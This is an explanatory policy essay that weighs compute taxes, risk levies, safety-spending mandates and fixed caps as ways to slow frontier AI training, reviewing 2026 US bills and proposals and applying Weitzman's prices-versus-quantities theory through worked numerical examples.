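# Taxes and risk levies on computing as a way to slow frontier AI

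## How a tax could slow AI training

Companies build AI models by running enormous numbers of arithmetic operations on specialized chips. This processing, called compute, is physical and expensive, and it is the main input of frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable models. A government that wanted to slow frontier development could therefore raise the price of compute, through a tax or some other charge, and let each lab decide how much to buy. The alternative is to cap how much each lab may use.

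In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort on the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They worried that the labs may be close to automating AI research, after which capabilities could grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They added that competitive pressure keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

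*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) called for slower gains in capability so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in the labs, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The speed limit is a waiting period before a lab may use a new frontier model to help build the next one. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, though Anthropic has so far adopted only 14 for itself (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). The government would also block new models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security (Deutscher, *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal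 safety efforts*, 2026). Amodei opposes a general pause, which he calls "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

All five elements are requirements or limits, and none puts a price on compute. Faivre and Cen (2026) point out in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that Amodei has discussed taxes elsewhere, but mainly as a way to redistribute income if AI displaces workers. The argument for using a tax to slow AI training comes from an older part of economics.

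### Costs that fall on other people

Suppose a brickworks burns coal, and its soot settles on the neighbors' houses and laundry. One more load of bricks earns the owner $100 but costs the neighbors $150 in washing and repainting. The owner makes the load anyway, because the neighbors pay the $150. Economists call a cost that falls on others and isn't included in the price of an activity an externality. In 1920 the British economist Arthur Pigou proposed that governments tax polluters by the cost of the harm to others (IMF 2010). A Pigouvian tax of $150 a load would stop this load, but not one worth $200 to the owner. By Pigou's reasoning, the $200 load should go ahead because the gain is larger than the harm.

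In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) models labs racing toward AI that surpasses human scientists. Extra speed can raise the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy every lab's stake. In this model, a lab that speeds up keeps the benefit of arriving earlier but takes into account only its own share of the added risk.

Suppose three labs are each worth $1 trillion, and one of them can finish a month sooner by accepting an extra one-in-a-thousand chance of a catastrophe that ruins all three. The expected loss is $3 billion, of which that lab bears $1 billion. If the month is worth $2 billion to the lab, it goes ahead, and the three labs together are worse off. People outside the industry would also suffer losses, but Gan's model leaves these out, so it compares the labs' choices only with what the labs themselves would want if they could agree.

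Some of that $2 billion may also come from the other two labs, since the first to arrive wins customers who would otherwise have gone to a rival. Gan treats this competition for customers as a separate reason to race. A tax meant to slow the labs has to outweigh both this incentive and the part of the danger that each lab ignores.

The comparison with bricks is weakest on the size of the harm. Neighbors can add up their laundry bills, but the harm from AI is harder to measure. Faivre and Cen count catastrophic risk among the externalities of AI, but they describe its probability and expected harm as inherently speculative. A legislature therefore cannot set the tax to match the harm, as Pigou proposed. It could instead decide how much it wants to slow training and raise the rate until training slows by that much.

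### Four instruments

A government could write the same aim into law in several ways, as the invented lines of statute below show. In them, "training run" means one continuous job that produces or improves a model, and "research compute" means all the computing a lab uses to develop models, including experiments and failed runs.

| Instrument | Invented line of statute |
| --- | --- |
| Compute tax | "A developer shall pay $1 for every hour that an AI chip spends on developing its models." |
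| Risk levy | "A developer shall pay 2 percent of its yearly compute spending if the regulator rates its most capable model as low risk, and 30 percent if the regulator rates it as high risk." |
| Safety-spending mandate | "A developer shall devote at least 20 percent of its research compute each year to safety research." |
| Fixed limit | "No developer shall use more than 10^27 operations for a single training run." |

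The compute tax is the same for every chip-hour. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume that chips in use in 2024 and 2025 rented for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. A tax of one dollar per chip-hour would have raised that price by between a third and two thirds. A lab willing to pay the tax could still use as many chips as it wanted.

Under the risk levy, a lab can cut its bill by making its models safer or by persuading the regulator that they are safe, so the levy's effect depends heavily on the quality of the assessment. The mandate raises no revenue, but it makes capability research more expensive. Under a 20 percent rule, a lab must use one chip-hour for safety work for every four it uses for capability research, and both draw on the same chips. The rule would not affect a lab that already used 20 percent of its chip-hours for safety.

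A fixed limit, which economists call a command-and-control rule, costs nothing to a lab that stays below it, and no lab can pay to exceed it. A government that sets a tax knows the price but has to guess how much computing labs will use. If it sets a limit instead, it knows the amount but has to guess the cost. Economists have long theorized about which wrong guess does more damage.

### Who pays, and what they do about it

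The company that owes a tax often doesn't bear all of it. Suppose a lab owes a tax of $1 per chip-hour on chips it rents from a cloud company for $2. If the cloud company fears losing the business and cuts its price to $1.70, the lab pays $2.70 in all, so it bears 70 cents of the tax and the cloud company bears 30. Economists call this division the incidence of the tax. In the standard theory, the two companies would bargain to the same split if the cloud company owed the tax instead. The side less able to change how much it buys or sells bears more of the tax.

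Only the 70 cents passed on to the lab gives it a reason to use less compute. The part of the tax that a cloud company or chipmaker absorbs from its profits brings in revenue without raising the lab's costs.

Faivre and Cen distinguish three responses to a corrective tax, which a company can combine. One is to do less of the taxed activity. For a lab, this would mean dropping its least promising experiments, training a smaller model or waiting. Progress then slows, though probably by a smaller percentage than compute falls. If, as Gan assumes, the pace of research at a given level of capability is proportional to the square root of the compute used, halving compute reduces the pace by about 29 percent.

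The company can also substitute something else for the taxed compute, and here a tax meant to slow AI differs from a tax on pollution. A lab that found a training method needing half the compute would serve the purpose of a tax meant to save electricity, but it would defeat a tax meant to delay dangerous capabilities, because the lab would get the same model and pay half as much. Faivre and Cen count substitution as a success only if it lowers the net harm rather than just moving it out of the tax's reach. Running the same job on chips in another country would fail that test.

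Finally, the company can pass the cost on to its customers. Higher prices reduce demand and therefore some of the revenue that pays for the next model, but this affects training only indirectly. When the harm arises in production and is irreversible, Faivre and Cen recommend charging the upstream activity directly.

They also report the objection that a firm may treat any corrective tax as a fee and carry on as long as paying it remains profitable. This is a serious problem when the companies are as well funded as the frontier labs, and whether it makes the tax ineffective depends on the rate.

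### Which computing to tax

A tax base is the quantity that a government taxes. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) mentions three candidates for AI: the electricity that data centers use, the carbon emissions from AI, and the number of operations each company performs. Electricity is the easiest to measure because utilities already meter it. But a tax with a broad base falls mostly on companies that are not at the frontier. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only around 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025.

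A lab uses compute in three main ways. The first is the final training run, which produces the model that the lab releases. The second is the work that comes before that run: smaller experiments, generating artificial training data, failed runs, and training models that the lab never releases. These first two uses together make up research compute. The third is inference, which means running a finished model for customers or for the lab's own staff.

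Final training runs account for a small share of compute spending, though they get most of the public attention. Denain and Wu, who work with Epoch AI, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, 9.6 percent of it on final runs. Aigazine puts inference at roughly another $2 billion, excluding what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models on its own machines. On these numbers, a 50 percent tax on final runs alone would have added about $240 million, or between 3 and 4 percent, to a $7 billion compute bill. The same rate on all research compute would have added $2.5 billion.

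The estimate of a tenth rests on little evidence. Epoch AI based it on reports of OpenAI's total spending and on its own calculations of what the released models cost to train. Denain and Wu then looked for the same pattern at two Chinese companies that had disclosed their research compute spending to list on the stock exchange. They found shares of 12.3 percent for Z.ai and 22.6 percent for MiniMax, with wide margins of error. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12 percent, with a plausible range of 6 to 24 percent. Both companies are far smaller than OpenAI. Z.ai spent $216 million on research compute and MiniMax spent $141 million.

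The figures also measure spending. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending. The OpenAI figure may also be out of date. Epoch AI reports that the company has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, about seven times its 2024 total, and the split may have changed since then. It seems safe to say that final runs use a minority of research compute, but "a tenth" is a rough guess at their share.

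The blogger felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, favors restricting research compute as a whole, because most algorithmic progress (better methods that give the same capability for less compute) happens there. A tax on final training runs alone would leave that work mostly untouched. It would prevent some discoveries, because, as felipecalerof acknowledges, some new methods can only be shown to work at full scale, and there would be fewer large runs to test them.

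Research compute is harder to measure than a final training run because it is spread across many small experiments instead of one very large job. A lab could label some of these experiments as inference to avoid the tax. Even for an honest lab, some compute can be hard to classify. When a lab uses its own model to write code for the next one, for example, the chips are running inference for the purpose of research. felipecalerof would count any compute that the company controls and whose output benefits its research.

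As of December 2026, no jurisdiction appears to tax training compute under any of these definitions. The closest example is in Virginia, where lawmakers approved a tax that Faivre and Cen describe as apparently the first in the US tied directly to data centers' electricity use. Electricity use is a poor proxy for training because data centers also use power to answer customers' questions. Members of Congress have proposed taxing AI companies on other bases, including their stock.

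## What the bills and written proposals would tax

Most of the AI taxes that American lawmakers drafted in 2026 are meant to raise money for displaced workers, communities near data centers or general budgets. The proposals meant to slow frontier development come from bloggers and a hackathon team, and most don't specify a rate. Even so, the bills show which quantities legislators think they can define in law, and that the rates they have been willing to propose are low.

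### Virginia's electricity tax

Accounts of Virginia's tax differ because the legislature considered more than one version. Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse* (2026) reports that in mid-June the state Senate's finance committee proposed a fee of $35 to $45 per kilowatt of output on data centers' diesel generators. The House of Delegates wanted no new charge. The budget that Governor Abigail Spanberger signed on June 30 instead taxes electricity use. Under the Virginia General Assembly's *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026), data center operators pay 1.1 cents for every kilowatt-hour they consume between July 2026 and June 2028, including electricity they generate themselves. Facilities that mainly provide internet access or communication services are exempt.

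The state keeps at most $600 million a year and refunds the rest in proportion to what each operator paid. Operators reach that ceiling when their combined use is about 55 billion kilowatt-hours a year. Above that level, the industry's total bill stops growing, although an operator that uses more still pays a larger share of it. If the state collected $800 million, it would refund a quarter of each operator's payment, and the effective rate would fall to about 0.8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

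Virginia also kept its sales tax exemption for data center equipment. Bloomberg Law puts the exemption's value at nearly $2 billion in fiscal 2025, about three times the maximum revenue from the new tax. *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax* (Wingfield, 2026) calls the result a compromise between keeping the incentive and raising revenue. A legislative subcommittee has until December 15, 2026, to recommend further ways to raise money from the industry.

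### The bills in Congress

Representative Andrea Salinas has proposed nearly the same tax for the whole country. Her *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026* would charge data centers with more than one megawatt of capacity 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. The money would go to public land, housing, hazardous waste cleanup, highways and energy technology. Salinas expects the tax to raise $1.76 billion a year, according to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*.

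Senator Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, would tax revenue instead. He released his plan in August 2026 as a white paper, the Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers*. Operators of data centers in the US would pay a "low single-digit" percentage of those data centers' revenue. The staff would exempt internet infrastructure, small in-house IT departments, and small local operators that don't sell to the largest cloud companies. All but the largest operators would also pay less on equipment from before 2024. Data centers in orbit would owe the tax if they served American customers, but the staff left open how to treat foreign data centers. The staff took comments until August 31 and planned to publish legal text in the fall.

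A plain revenue tax would miss the training a lab does in its own data center, because no sale takes place. The staff therefore propose a minimum revenue figure for the biggest companies, which would add up part of the price of the buildings and equipment, yearly expenses such as wages and electricity, and a profit margin. The company would owe tax on this figure or on its actual revenue, whichever was higher. The rule might cover operators with more than $25 billion of data center assets. It might also cover any data center that provides more than half its services to one customer, if that customer spends at least $2 billion a year on such services. This is the closest any of these bills comes to taxing research compute. The staff want to raise money for affected workers and communities, not to slow AI, and they write that their proposals "will not end data center development".

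Wyden would also withdraw existing tax breaks from new data centers. Senator Mark Warner's S. 5054, the *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026*, targets one of them. Companies normally deduct the price of equipment from taxable profit over several years, as it wears out, but current law lets them deduct all of it in the first year (100 percent bonus depreciation). Warner's bill would end bonus depreciation for new property in AI data centers, defined as data centers that have at least one graphics processor and devote at least 20 percent of their use to AI. Data centers with a gold or platinum rating under LEED, a green building standard, would keep the benefit. The law firm King & Spalding, in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), points out that the bill doesn't explain how to calculate the 20 percent.

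The company would still deduct the full price, but later. Suppose it buys $1 billion of chips, pays corporate tax at 21 percent and must spread the deduction evenly over five years. If it discounts future money at 8 percent a year, the delay costs it about $29 million, or just under 3 percent of the price. Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson estimate in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment* that the bill would raise $29.9 billion from 2027 to 2036. Yearly revenue turns negative in 2034, when companies would be taking the deductions they had postponed. Warner introduced the bill on July 21. King & Spalding thought it unlikely to pass before the end of the session but expected the issue to return in 2027.

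Representative Greg Casar's H.R. 10044, the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), would tax the use of models. Models read and write text in small pieces called tokens, and developers usually charge business customers by the token. Large AI companies would pay 2 percent of the value of their tokens or 3 percent of their revenue from AI services, whichever is more (Osmonbekov 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). These rates would apply while unemployment is at or below 5 percent and would rise with unemployment above that level. According to PolicyRisk's summary, the bill would measure unemployment by U-4, which includes people who have given up looking for work, and would exempt some research and nonprofit uses. A company that runs an openly published model would owe the tax if it used the model to cut its workforce costs. Amodei has also suggested a 3 percent tax on revenue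 from model use.

The tax would pay for public jobs. Casar wrote in The American Prospect that he also wants the tax "to slow down job loss", so it is meant to deter automation, not the training of AI models. He introduced the bill on August 6, and the House referred it to two committees.

Training yields nothing for sale until the model is finished, so Casar's tax would mostly miss training. In *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), his office describes the token measure as the value of the tokens that companies sell, but PolicyRisk describes it as the value of the tokens they process. The wider definition could also tax labs' heavy use of their own models in research.

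Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time 50 percent tax, payable in stock, on AI companies with more than $200 million in receipts, according to Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity*. The tax would change who owns the labs without changing the price of their compute.

### The effect on one more training run

Consider a training run that uses 10 million chip-hours, rented at $2 each, for a total of $20 million. Assume that each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws 1.5 kilowatts, and that the lab ends up paying the full amount of every tax.

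| Measure | What it would charge for | Added to the $20 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Virginia's tax | 15 million kilowatt-hours at 1.1 cents | $165,000 |
| Salinas's bill | 15 million kilowatt-hours at 1 cent | $150,000 |
| Wyden's plan, at an assumed 3 percent | $20 million of chip rental | $600,000 |
| Warner's bill | New equipment only | $0 on chips already in use |
| Casar's bill | Tokens or revenue from AI services | $0 |

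A 3 percent tax would not make a lab cancel a promising run. Wyden's tax would add even less if the lab used its own data center, because most of the minimum revenue depends on buildings, equipment and staff that the lab pays for anyway. One more run would add only the cost of its electricity. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost $1.2 million, and the tax on it would be $36,000 plus a little for the profit margin. A lab deciding whether to build another data center would have to consider the tax on all of these costs.

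A low tax on revenue can still take a large share of profit. A 4 percent revenue tax would take 40 percent of the profit of an operator with a 10 percent profit margin, and an operator with a 2 percent margin would owe twice its profit. Lautz and colleagues use the same range to argue against Wyden's plan. If they are right, the tax would discourage cloud companies with thin margins from building data centers more than it would discourage a rich lab from filling one.

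### Proposals meant to slow development

An early design from an AI governance hackathon works out the tax from P, the number of parameters in a model (the adjustable values that training sets), and D, the amount of training data in bytes:

Tax = γ × P × D

The government would choose γ, a price that can differ between text, images and other types of data. In the design's worked example, ChatGPT is taxed $1 billion and is assumed to have 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of training text. This requires a γ of about 1.27 × 10^-16 dollars. At the same γ, a skin cancer detector with 800,000 parameters and 7.2 gigabytes of images would owe 73 cents. A tax-free allowance could exempt such small projects. Developers who trained an existing model further would pay only for the data they added, so splitting the training into stages wouldn't lower the bill.

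The number of operations in a training run is roughly proportional to parameters times data, so this formula is close to a tax on operations. A company that reproduces last year's frontier model would owe as much as the company that first built it, although the second model probably adds less danger.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz would tax large training runs at a higher rate than small ones. His *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy* responds to a proposal for a small tax on every request a program sends to a model. He objected that companies would send fewer, longer requests and train the most powerful models they could, to make each request worth the tax. He argued that a steep tax on large training runs would instead favor smaller models, and would be easier to enforce because officials could check whether the developer of any model in use had paid.

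Mowshowitz gives no formula. If the tax rose with the square of the operations, a run twice as large would owe four times as much. Ten runs, each a tenth the size of a large one, would together owe a tenth as much as the large one, so most of a lab's experiments would go almost untaxed. A steep tax would also fall quickly as methods improved. A lab that learned to train the same model with half the operations would owe a quarter as much. The hackathon team preferred simple multiplication partly for this reason, warning that under a very steep formula one unexpected advance could make a prohibitive tax trivial.

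In June 2026, felipecalerof proposed taxing all the research compute a company uses in a year at a rising rate, so a company would gain nothing by splitting one large run into several small ones. Small companies would owe nothing. Above a threshold, the rate would climb until the company reached a hard cap. A separate cap on single runs would keep a company from using its whole allowance on one giant model.

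The proposal contains no rates, so this example uses an invented schedule. The first $1 billion of research compute is free of tax, the next $4 billion is taxed at 20 percent, and spending from $5 billion to the cap of $10 billion is taxed at 100 percent. A lab that spends $6 billion owes $1.8 billion. Its next dollar of computing costs $2, which matters more for its decisions than the total bill. felipecalerof would count operations instead of dollars, because companies could manipulate spending figures more easily. The law would also have to treat related firms as one, or a lab could divide itself into several companies that each stayed below the threshold.

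felipecalerof keeps the cap partly because some harms could arrive suddenly, and partly because a tax weakens with time. As models become more valuable, labs will pay more for compute, and the same rate will slow them less. felipecalerof sees an advantage in this too. Under a strict cap, better chips and methods pile up unused and can produce a sudden jump when the cap ends, whereas under a tax some of that progress happens along the way.

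### Operations, chips, electricity, tokens or revenue

Operations are the tax base closest to what these writers want to restrain, but more efficient methods shrink that base. In *Position* (2026), Irwin, Wu and Barez use this to argue for taxing tokens. They imagine a model that writes the code for a website in 1,000 tokens, and a developer who then halves the operations it needs to do so. The website is worth as much as before and replaces as much human work, but a tax on operations raises half as much, while a tax on tokens raises the same amount.

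This is true of a fixed tax per token. But Irwin and colleagues propose a percentage of the price, 10% in their example, and Casar's bill also taxes tokens by value. If competition forces the developer to pass the saving on and the price per token halves, the tax per token halves too.

A steady token tax would be of limited use for slowing training. Tokens measure how much people use a model, while the catastrophic risks that felipecalerof worries about come mostly from more capable models. A lab could train a dangerous model before selling any tokens. Irwin and colleagues want to offset economic harm, and they would exempt businesses that buy AI as an input to something else. A legislature worried about capabilities would do better to tax computing operations and raise the rate as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, the rate would have to double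 every year to keep the tax on that capability the same.

Chips are easier to count than operations. Mowshowitz suggests taxing chips when companies make or sell them, which would also create a record of who owns them. The buyer would pay only once, so the tax would not discourage further training runs on chips already installed. It would slow the growth of a lab's total capacity, whether the chips were for training or for serving customers.

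An electricity tax is limited in a different way, because power is a small part of the cost of AI training. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the chip in the example above uses 12 cents of electricity in an hour that costs $2. A tax that doubled the price of power would raise the cost of that hour by only 6 percent, and the tax on the same training run would be lower on newer chips that do more work per kilowatt-hour.

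Companies already record revenue in their accounts, but it comes after the training that a government might want to slow. A lab with patient investors can train for years before it earns much. Wyden's minimum revenue partly solves this problem because it is in effect a tax on costs.

### Raising money and reducing the activity

In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, Tracy Gordon and Elena Patel argue that the debate has a conflict at its center: a tax that sharply reduces AI use destroys its own base, while one that raises serious money probably does little to slow AI down. This conflict begins only above a certain tax rate. Suppose labs use 100 million chip-hours at $2 each and cut their use by three quarters whenever the price doubles. A tax of 10 cents per chip-hour would raise about $9 million and reduce use by 9 percent. A tax of $2 would raise $50 million and reduce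 use by 75 percent. At $6, use would fall by 94 percent and revenue would drop to about $38 million. Raising the tax therefore serves both aims up to $2, but beyond that it lowers revenue, which gives a government that depends on the money a reason not to raise it further.

Supporters of a compute tax have different aims. The Nobel laureate Simon Johnson told the Wall Street Journal that it is a "sensible policy lever to slow down automation" (quoted in Albrecht 2026, *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*). Andrew Yang, who ran for president in 2020 on a promise of a guaranteed income, is also campaigning for a compute tax. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson may have the best argument for it. He points out that a company with 1,000 workers pays more tax than a company with the same revenue and 1,000 machines. A tax on the machines' computing would narrow the difference.

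The economist Anton Korinek is at most a partial supporter. He and his coauthor Lockwood worry that AI will shrink the wages on which governments now rely. In their model, as Irwin and colleagues present it, taxes on labor can raise at most this share of GDP:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how strongly the taxable labor base responds to taxes. If ε is 0.5, a rise in capital's share from 40 to 80 percent would cut the maximum from about 46 to 18 percent of GDP. Korinek and Lockwood would replace the lost revenue by taxing consumption, including AI services. They compare a tax on compute itself to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution", and Korinek expects that it "would raise a little bit of money".

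Albrecht builds his main objection on the same point. Under a well-known result by the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, governments should tax finished goods rather than inputs, so that producers keep using the most efficient methods. Compute is an input to drug research, weather forecasting and fraud detection, and a tax on it would raise the cost of all three. He adds that legislators would struggle to define compute. Companies could get around a narrow definition by relabeling their computing, and a broad one would cover phones and video games.

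The Diamond–Mirrlees argument is strong against a general compute tax meant to raise money. It is weaker against a tax on frontier research, because the result assumes that production doesn't harm outsiders, and such harm is the reason for the tax. Albrecht distrusts claims about these harms. He thinks it plausible that compute benefits outsiders instead, in which case a government should subsidize it. He accepts that a tax would reduce the use of AI, and that people who want less of it might find the tax sensible.

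*Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, from the think tank ITIF, puts more weight on lost growth. Official projections put US productivity growth at 1.4 percent a year through 2035, compared with over 3 percent in many years of the 1960s, and ITIF expects AI to help close the gap. It also doubts that the government needs a new source of revenue. By its calculation, labor's share of income, now about 57 percent, would have to fall by 5 percentage points in one year before tax revenue declined. People who fear a catastrophe won't find the revenue argument relevant, but a successful slowdown would give up some of the growth ITIF expects from AI.

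Leddy reports that Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warns that blocking data centers would send them abroad. Like Wyden, he would still end their subsidies, because he expects companies to build the centers anyway.

### Getting a tax through Congress

In the US Congress, a tax has a procedural advantage over a fixed limit. Most contested bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate, but budget reconciliation lets a simple majority pass changes to taxes and spending once both houses have adopted a budget resolution that calls for them. Under the Byrd rule, any senator can object to a provision that doesn't change revenue or spending, or whose effect on the budget is "merely incidental" to its purpose, and overruling a valid objection takes 60 votes. A cap on training compute would almost certainly be removed from the bill under this rule, while a compute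 tax that raised billions would probably stay in. Congress used reconciliation in 2022 to pass a charge on methane emissions from oil and gas facilities. A tax so high that nobody paid it would be easier to challenge, so the procedure favors rates low enough that much of the taxed computing would continue.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. Bills from the old Congress expire in early January 2027, so Warner, Casar and Salinas would have to reintroduce theirs. Their party will then control the committees that write tax law, and Wyden is in line to chair the one in the Senate. Democrats could pass an AI tax through reconciliation without any Republican votes, but President Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses. Until his term ends in January 2029, a federal tax on compute therefore needs either his signature or many Republican votes.

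## What economic theory says about taxes and fixed limits

A tax is not necessarily a better way to restrain AI than a cap, even though Congress may find it easier to pass. Economists have debated this choice for fifty years, mostly over pollution, and much of their reasoning applies to AI too.

### Prices against quantities

Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) is the standard treatment, and it begins with a regulator who knows everything. Such a regulator could find the amount of compute at which one more unit would do as much harm as it is worth to the labs. The regulator could then cap compute at that amount or set a tax per unit equal to the harm from the last unit, and the labs would use the same amount either way.

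A tax and a cap have different effects only when the regulator has to guess how much compute is worth to labs. Under a tax, labs use more compute than the regulator expected if it turns out to be worth more to them. Under a cap, they use the same amount either way, but the last unit may be worth far more or less than the harm it does. Both rules usually miss the best amount, and Weitzman asked which one causes the smaller loss on average.

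He wrote about regulating something desirable, such as clean air. The equivalent here is compute that labs give up. Its cost is the value the labs lose, and its benefit is the harm that other people avoid. Weitzman assumed that, near the target, the cost and benefit of giving up one more unit change along straight lines, and that the regulator's mistake about cost moves that line up or down without tilting it. The advantage of the best tax over the best cap is then:

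Δ ≈ σ²B″ / (2C″²) + σ² / (2C″)

- Δ is the average gain from choosing the tax, in money. If it is negative, the cap is better.
- σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about what the next unit is worth to the labs.
- C″ measures how quickly the value of the next unit falls as labs use more compute.
- B″ is zero if every unit does the same harm. It is negative if each unit does more harm than the one before.

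The tax is better when C″ is larger than the size of B″, that is, when the value of another unit falls faster than its harm rises. A larger σ² makes the choice matter more without changing which rule is better. The regulator's uncertainty about the harm doesn't appear in the formula. If the regulator misjudges the harm of every unit by the same amount, the mistake causes the same loss under the tax as under the cap, provided it is unrelated to what compute is worth to the labs.

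### A worked example

Suppose labs use q units of compute a year. After they pay for the chips, the next unit is worth either 10 − q or 14 − q to them. The labs know which is true, but the regulator thinks the two are equally likely. Each unit causes 7 in harm to other people.

Under a tax of 7, labs buy compute until the next unit is worth 7 to them, so they use 3 units in the low case and 7 in the high case. A regulator that prefers a cap sets it at 5 units, where the average value of the next unit across the two cases, 12 − q, equals 7. Labs would use 10 or 14 units without any rule, so they use all 5 units in both cases. The net gain below is the value of the compute to the labs minus the harm. Tax payments cancel out because the government receives what the labs pay.

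| Value of the next unit | Net gain under a tax of 7 | Net gain under a cap of 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 − q | 4.5 (3 units used) | 2.5 (5 units used) |
| 14 − q | 24.5 (7 units used) | 22.5 (5 units used) |
| Average | 14.5 | 12.5 |

The tax does better than the cap by 2, which matches the formula when σ² = 4, C″ = 1 and B″ = 0. In the low case the cap lets labs use two units that are worth less than the harm they do, and in the high case it blocks two units that are worth more than their harm.

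Now suppose a disaster begins if use reaches 6 units. The tax of 7 leads to 7 units of use half the time, so the cap is better if the disaster costs more than 4. But the regulator could instead raise the tax to slightly above 8. Labs would then use either about 2 units or just under 6, and the average net gain would be about 14, which is still higher than under the cap.

This works only because the regulator knows the most that compute could be worth. If there were also a 10 percent chance that the next unit is worth 20 − q, with the remaining probability split equally between the other two cases, the regulator would need a tax slightly above 14 to rule out the disaster. Labs would then use no compute in the two likelier cases, and the average net gain would fall to about 6, compared with 16.5 under the cap of 5. The cap does better here because the regulator knows the danger point but is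 very unsure how much labs would pay.

Weitzman had similar cases in mind when he wrote that prices "can be a disastrous choice of instrument far more often than quantities can". One of his examples is the level of pollution that makes a river just unfit for swimming. Another is a rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft, where offering a price for flights would not guarantee that enough planes arrived.

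### Harm that jumps at an unknown point

felipecalerof applies this reasoning to AI and recommends caps for catastrophic risks, which may appear suddenly at some level of capability, and taxes for unemployment and other harms that grow smoothly. The argument is sound if the government knows roughly where the jump is. At present it doesn't, and the theory is less favorable to caps when the danger point could be almost anywhere.

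For example, suppose the disaster would cause 84 of harm and is equally likely to begin at any point between 0 and 12 units. Each extra unit then adds a one-in-twelve chance of disaster, or 7 of expected harm. Expected harm therefore rises steadily, even though the actual harm would come in one jump. This is the same as the first example, so the tax again does better than the fixed limit by 2.

There are two good replies to this calculation. It treats a certain loss of 7 as equal to a one-in-twelve chance of losing 84, but a government might reasonably accept a higher expected loss to avoid a catastrophe. The government may also learn more about where the danger lies, for example by testing current models for dangerous capabilities. If the tests narrowed the danger point to between 5 and 7 units, expected harm would rise steeply in that range and the cap would regain its advantage.

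A stronger argument for the cap is that the condition that errors about harm are unrelated to errors about value probably fails in AI. A discovery that makes the next chip-hour more valuable to a lab often does so by making the next model more capable, and a more capable model may be more dangerous. Suppose each unit does 5 of harm when its value is 10 − q, and 9 when its value is 14 − q. The average harm per unit is still 7, but the tax now allows the most compute when compute does the most harm. The tax yields an average net gain of 10.5, and the cap yields 12.5. Weitzman's formula accounts for this by subtracting the covariance of the two errors, divided by C″, from the tax's advantage. That term is 4 here, so the tax's advantage of 2 becomes a disadvantage of 2.

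The relation need not always hold. If a lab wants more compute because advertisers have started paying for chatbot traffic, the danger hasn't changed. But for frontier research compute, the relation seems to be the best theoretical reason to prefer a cap.

### Why the case for a carbon tax doesn't carry over

Many economists prefer to tax carbon dioxide, and two of their reasons are weaker for AI. One is that a tax works well with many independent polluters, because those that can clean up cheaply do most of the cutting without the regulator having to find them. In Weitzman's formula for n similar producers, the harm term shrinks to ρ + (1 − ρ)/n of its size, where ρ is the correlation between their costs. If σ² = 4 and C″ = 1 as before, but harm rises steeply (B″ = −3), the cap does better than the tax by 4 with one producer. With five independent producers, the tax does better by 0.8. If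 the five producers' costs have a correlation of 0.8, the cap does better by about 3.

There are few frontier labs, and they use similar chips and methods, so news that raises the value of compute for one is likely to raise it for the others. This makes them look more like the correlated group than the independent one.

The other reason is that carbon dioxide accumulates. Weitzman (2018) explains in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing* that emissions over five or ten years are a tiny fraction of the carbon dioxide already in the atmosphere. One more ton therefore does about the same harm whether emissions in that period are high or low, which favors a tax.

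The knowledge that labs gain from research also accumulates, but much faster. OpenAI plans to spend about seven times as much on compute in 2026 as it did in 2024, which is growth of about 2.6 times a year. If spending grows steadily at that rate, each year accounts for about 60 percent of the company's total spending to date. A mistake in one year's tax could therefore change the total a great deal.

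### Operations that differ in danger

A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, but felipecalerof points out that a computing operation in frontier research isn't interchangeable with one at a startup. A common objection to compute taxes goes further, claiming that the first lab to reach a dangerous capability does most of the harm, because it moves the frontier, and that labs that match it later add little. If so, a uniform charge would be too low for the first lab and too high for everyone else.

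Suppose the first training run of a certain size does $10 billion of expected harm and three later copies do $1 billion each. A tax equal to the average harm charges every run $3.25 billion. A developer that values the first run at $5 billion still goes ahead, although the expected harm is $10 billion. The tax also deters a developer that values a copy at $2 billion, which is more than the $1 billion of harm the copy is expected to do.

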